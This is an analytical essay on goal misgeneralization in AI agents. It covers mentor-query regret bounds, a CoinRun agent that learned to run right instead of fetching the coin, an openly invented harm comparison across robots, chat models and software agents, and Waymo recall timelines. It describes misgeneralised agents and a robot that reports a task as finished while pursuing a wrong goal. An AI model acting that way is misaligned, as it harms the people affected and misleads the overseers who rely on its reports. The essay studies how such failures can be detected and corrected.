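Most theoretical guarantees for learning agents avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error or that someone regularly resets it. Others compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because all its remaining actions are equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the mentor goes to Heaven while the agent goes to Hell, the agent's loss, or regret, is T − 1 over T steps.

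They then let the agent ask the mentor what to do. Their method works like this:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action for the current situation.
2. The agent checks whether the mentor has ever chosen that action in a similar situation.
3. If so, the agent takes the action. If not, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do, and remembers the answer.

Plaut and colleagues assume that knowledge carries over between similar situations. If the agent uses the mentor's choice from one situation in another, the resulting loss must be at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. They prove that, if the mentor's behaviour is also simple enough to learn, the agent's regret and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than T, the number of time steps. In the long run, the agent therefore does almost as well as the mentor and asks for help less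 and less often.

However, the long run may be very long. If we ignore constants and slower-growing factors, both quantities grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Over a million decisions, an agent would ask about 3% of the time if one number described each situation, and about 53% of the time if it took ten. A single camera image contains many thousands. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't ready for practical use, though they expect that giving the agent some initial data would help considerably.

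Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, without the assumption about the mentor, any agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. They aim to keep the total chance of catastrophe small, because a low average can be misleading. An agent with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe at each decision has a 63% chance of causing at least one over 1,000 decisions.

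### Whether a robot can ask in time

In the proof, the mentor's answer always arrives before the agent acts. A robot deciding what to do with some pills can wait for an answer, but one holding a patient who has started to slip can't. A person may need 0.7 seconds just to press a stop button and would need longer to give advice.

The proof also relies on the agent recognising an unfamiliar situation by measuring exactly how far it is from those the agent has asked about. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which nobody knows how to build. This is harder for robots because their cameras and other sensors can miss a detail that matters.

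A wrong goal can prevent an agent from noticing the detail that should make it ask for help. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that had learned to run right in the game CoinRun instead of fetching the coin. They let it ask for help when it was unsure of its next move, with a second agent, trained with the coin in random places, as the mentor. Asking improved the results, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin. Asking at random moments worked better.

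To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs to decide when the agent should ask, this time on levels where the coin had moved. The program given the screen image had the agent ask 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal features had the agent ask less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's network doesn't represent the coin at all. The agent had never needed such a representation because running right was enough.

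A robot that has learned to make rooms look tidy might likewise fail to identify the objects on a nightstand. It would then have no reason to ask before throwing away the pills there. In contrast, the attention of the robot model π0.5 followed a moved object even when its arm didn't, so a detector that monitored the network's attention might have caught that error.

### A comparison with invented figures

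Neither theory gives an operator a usable number, but a rough estimate needs only multiplication:

harms = decisions per day × share that go wrong × share of those that do harm × days until the correction

The figures below are invented, except the share of tool calls that are irreversible (0.8%), which comes from Anthropic's sample. For now, every harm counts the same.

| | Robots | Chat model | Software agents |
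|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per day | 5 million (10,000 robots, 500 each) | 1 billion answers | 100 million tool calls |
| How often the wrong goal matters | 1 in 10 million decisions | 1 in 10 million answers | 1 in 100,000 of the 0.8% of calls that are irreversible |
| Misgeneralised actions per day | 0.5 | 100 | 8 |
| Share that do harm | All | 1 in 100, because most readers don't act on them | All |
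| Days until the correction | 14 | 4 | 7 |
| Expected harms | 7 | 4 | 56 |

On these figures, a misgeneralised action by a robot does 100 times as much harm on average as one by a chat model, because 99 in 100 readers don't act on the chat model's answer. That supports the original claim. But a misgeneralised action by a software agent does as much harm as one by a robot, as predicted in the reply. Software agents do the most harm overall because so many of them are at work. Their error rate per call is slightly lower than the robots' error rate per decision (0.8 in 10 million), but they make 20 times as many decisions a day.

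The chat model produces by far the most misgeneralised actions, 400 in four days, but does the least harm. The harm ranking depends entirely on the guess that one reader in 100 acts on a bad answer.

### What would change the ranking

| Change | Robots | Chat model | Software agents | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 4 | 56 | Agents |
| Each robot harm is ten times as severe | 70 | 4 | 56 | Robots |
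| The trigger is ten times as common for robots only | 70 | 4 | 56 | Robots |
| The trigger is ten times as common for all three | 70 | 40 | 560 | Agents |
| One reader in 20 acts on a bad answer | 7 | 20 | 56 | Agents, with the chat model second |
| Every correction takes seven days | 3.5 | 7 | 56 | Agents, with the chat model second |
| Correcting the robots takes 120 days | 60 | 4 | 56 | Robots |
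| Correcting the agents takes 18 hours | 7 | 4 | 6 | Robots |
| The fleet grows to 100,000 robots | 70 | 4 | 56 | Robots |

In the row about severity, the robots' 70 means the equivalent of 70 ordinary harms.

If robots cause the largest loss, the most likely reason is the severity of their harms. They cause more loss than the agents once an average robot harm is more than eight times as bad as an average agent harm. That is easy to believe if the robots lift patients and the agents mostly lose files that someone can recreate, but much harder to believe if the robots sort parcels behind a fence and the agents handle payments. The chat model causes more loss than the robots if its average harm is only 1.75 times as bad as theirs, which is possible if the people who act on its answers are ill or in distress.

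An average can also obscure a rare but very large loss. Suppose 99 in 100 robot harms cost £1,000 and the other costs £2 million. The average is about £21,000, so seven harms have an expected cost of about £147,000. But there is a 93% chance that none of the seven costs £2 million, in which case the operator pays only £7,000. An operator who estimates the average cost from a few such incidents will therefore usually set it far too low.

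The trigger rate is the hardest figure to estimate, because developers who knew what the trigger was would have fixed the fault. It affects the ranking only if it differs between the systems. Home robots may meet more unfamiliar situations because every home is different, but a chat model with a billion users can receive stranger inputs than a parcel-sorting robot ever will.

The time it takes to correct a wrong goal depends partly on the operator. The robots do more harm than the chat model in the first comparison only because they take longer to correct. With equal delays, the chat model does twice as much harm as the robots.

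### How long corrections take

Four days for a chat model is close to the time OpenAI took to roll back the GPT-4o update. Two weeks for a robot fleet may be optimistic, judging by Waymo's cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of the school bus violations, which shows how the time was spent.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since the first known error |
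|---|---|---|
| 22 September | A car slows for a school bus and then drives on too early | 0 |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause | 9 to 39 |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a correction outside its normal schedule | 38 |
| 5 November | The first cars receive it | 44 |
| 17 November | The last cars receive it | 56 |

About two thirds of the eight weeks passed before Waymo decided to release the correction. The cause was hard to foresee because the features that keep the cars from blocking buses led to problems only after Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. In the invented comparison, a 56-day delay would raise the robots' harms from 7 to 28.

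A first correction may also fail. If each attempt takes 14 days and has a 50% chance of working, the expected delay is 28 days. Waymo's first school bus correction apparently didn't fully work, and something similar has happened on motorways. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove into motorway construction zones in April and May 2026. Waymo updated the whole affected fleet by 29 June. But The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo issued another recall in November because cars were entering closed lanes, and that a remedy was still in development. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from those events.

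An operator can restrict a system before correcting it, as Waymo did after the flooded road. Waymo restricted motorway driving the day after seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May, but the last cars didn't get new software until six weeks later. If the operator of the invented robot fleet could stop the relevant task within a day of the first error, the expected number of further harms would fall from 7 to 0.5. Stopping a task works less well when patients depend on the robots to get out of bed.

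### When every copy makes the same mistake

If 10,000 copies of one model are tidying bedrooms, they will all make the same mistake whenever they meet the same conditions, whereas 10,000 people would make different mistakes on different days. This is a shared-weight failure. If the conditions arise in many places at once, the errors will too.

The motorway incidents came in clusters. Five Waymo cars drove past closure signs in Phoenix on 19 April 2026, and seven entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May. According to NHTSA, the software in the May incidents either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Only the second cause would resemble a wrong goal, but in either case, each car that met the same lane closure was likely to handle it in the same way.

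A quick response prevents less harm when the harms are clustered. Suppose a fleet is expected to cause seven harms in two weeks. If they happen independently, about one every two days, stopping the fleet within a day of the first prevents most of the others. But if a city-wide event triggers all seven in the same minute, stopping the fleet a day later prevents none of them. In Christiano's bound, k is at least the number of copies that act before anyone can respond.

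Copies of a system can also request help at the same time, which can delay the answers. A fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. SFCTA, the city's transport authority, says that more than 1,500 cars stalled and that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

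At a hearing in March, Waymo said it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Even if all 70 had been on duty and each had answered one request a minute, 1,500 simultaneous requests would have taken them over 20 minutes. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold to Waymo. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management and not of the cars' software. It was sensible for each car to ask for help, but the system depended on the cars not all asking at once. Plaut and colleagues' proof doesn't cover simultaneous requests, because it has one agent and a mentor who is always free.

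Shared weights also let a developer give every copy of a model the same correction, whereas when one driver learns from an accident, other drivers mostly don't. This is one reason a fleet can become safer than human drivers even though its errors come in clusters.

Releasing a new version to a few robots first limits how many can fail at once, but it may not reveal a rare fault. If 100 of the 10,000 hypothetical robots try the new version for two weeks, they make 700,000 decisions. If the fault is triggered once in 10 million decisions, there is only about a 7% chance that it will appear during the trial, so the other 9,900 robots would probably get the faulty version too. Using different models in different parts of the fleet protects it for longer, provided that the models don't share the fault, but each model needs its own tests and corrections.

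### The first harm

The comparison counts the harms that happen while people prepare a correction. If they learn about the fault only because it has hurt someone, that first harm must be added, which brings the totals to 8 for the robots, 5 for the chat model and 57 for the agents. Cutting the delay to zero would still leave the first harm in each case. That harm is small if a chat model has upset a customer, but it may be most of the loss if a robot has killed a patient.

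The first error may harm no one, however. Waymo found its first known school bus error through its own monitoring, and no child was hurt. Suppose one in 20 of the robots' misgeneralised actions injures someone and the operator notices the harmless ones. The first error then has a 95% chance of being a harmless warning. Even if the correction takes 14 days, the expected number of injuries falls from 8 to 0.4. The operator has to look for these warnings, because a robot that competently pursues a wrong goal reports the task as finished.
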